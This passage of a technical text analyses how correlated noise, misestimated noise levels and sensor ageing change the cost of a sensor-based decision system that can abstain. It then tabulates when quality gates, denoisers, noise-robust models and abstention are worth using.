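The gain also depends on the noise being independent between readings. If half the noise variance comes from the vibrating pipe and is shared by the readings, the combination has a loss of 0.49 when the system accounts for this. If the system treats the noise as independent, it abstains too rarely and the loss is 0.66, hardly better than using one reading.

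Estimating the noise from how much the four readings differ makes matters worse. A shared vibration doesn't make them differ, so over many groups of readings the system would estimate a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. This would make it even more confident and raise the cost to 0.81. One reading with the correct noise level would be better than four with this estimate. If the vibration changes between groups, it does show up in the variance of the group averages, which would be about 1.63 instead of the 1.13 implied by the system's estimate.

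The system also needs the correct noise level. If the sensor ages until σ = 2 and the system still assumes σ = 1, the average cost rises to 1.15, as it did for the single aged sensor. But here the extra noise shows up in the differences among the four readings, because it is independent across readings.

The model's training has its effect through the same number. Noise injection would not change the answers, because the best answer is "open" for any average above zero, whatever the noise level. But training at the right noise level would give the model the right probabilities, which the abstention rule relies on.

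### Conditions for each intervention

To compare the options, an operator can run the system on a labelled sample of clean and noisy inputs, first with each intervention alone and then in combination, and calculate the average cost each time. An intervention that lowers the error rate when used alone may raise the cost of the whole system when added to another, as the filters did for most of the noise-injected networks. The table lists what to check before relying on each intervention.

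| Condition | Quality gate | Denoiser | Noise-robust model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable noise | Its measurements must react to the noise that causes errors | The noise should resemble the noise in its training | Training must cover the range of noise in use | The threshold needs labelled noisy cases or a known noise level |
| Access to the model | None, but suitable limits depend on the model's errors | None, but the choice of filter and strength depends on the model | The ability to retrain the model or choose another | Confidence scores, repeated runs or an outside wrapper |
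| Delay and computing cost | Usually low, plus the time to get a new input | Applies to every input and ranges from negligible to several times the model's own cost | Mostly in training | None for an existing score, about five times the model's cost for five runs, plus any reviewer's time |
| Value of clean accuracy | Accuracy stays the same, but the gate refuses some good inputs | Accuracy may fall unless software can switch the filter off | Accuracy often falls slightly | Accuracy stays the same, but the system acts on fewer clean inputs |
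| Safe fallback | Necessary if nobody can supply a better input | Unnecessary for mild noise, necessary if the noise has destroyed the answer | Unnecessary for mild noise, necessary if the noise has destroyed the answer | Always necessary |
| A way to notice failure | Check the model's errors on both accepted and refused inputs | Compare errors with and without the filter | Test on kinds of noise absent from training | Check correct answers for a random sample of the cases on which the system acted |
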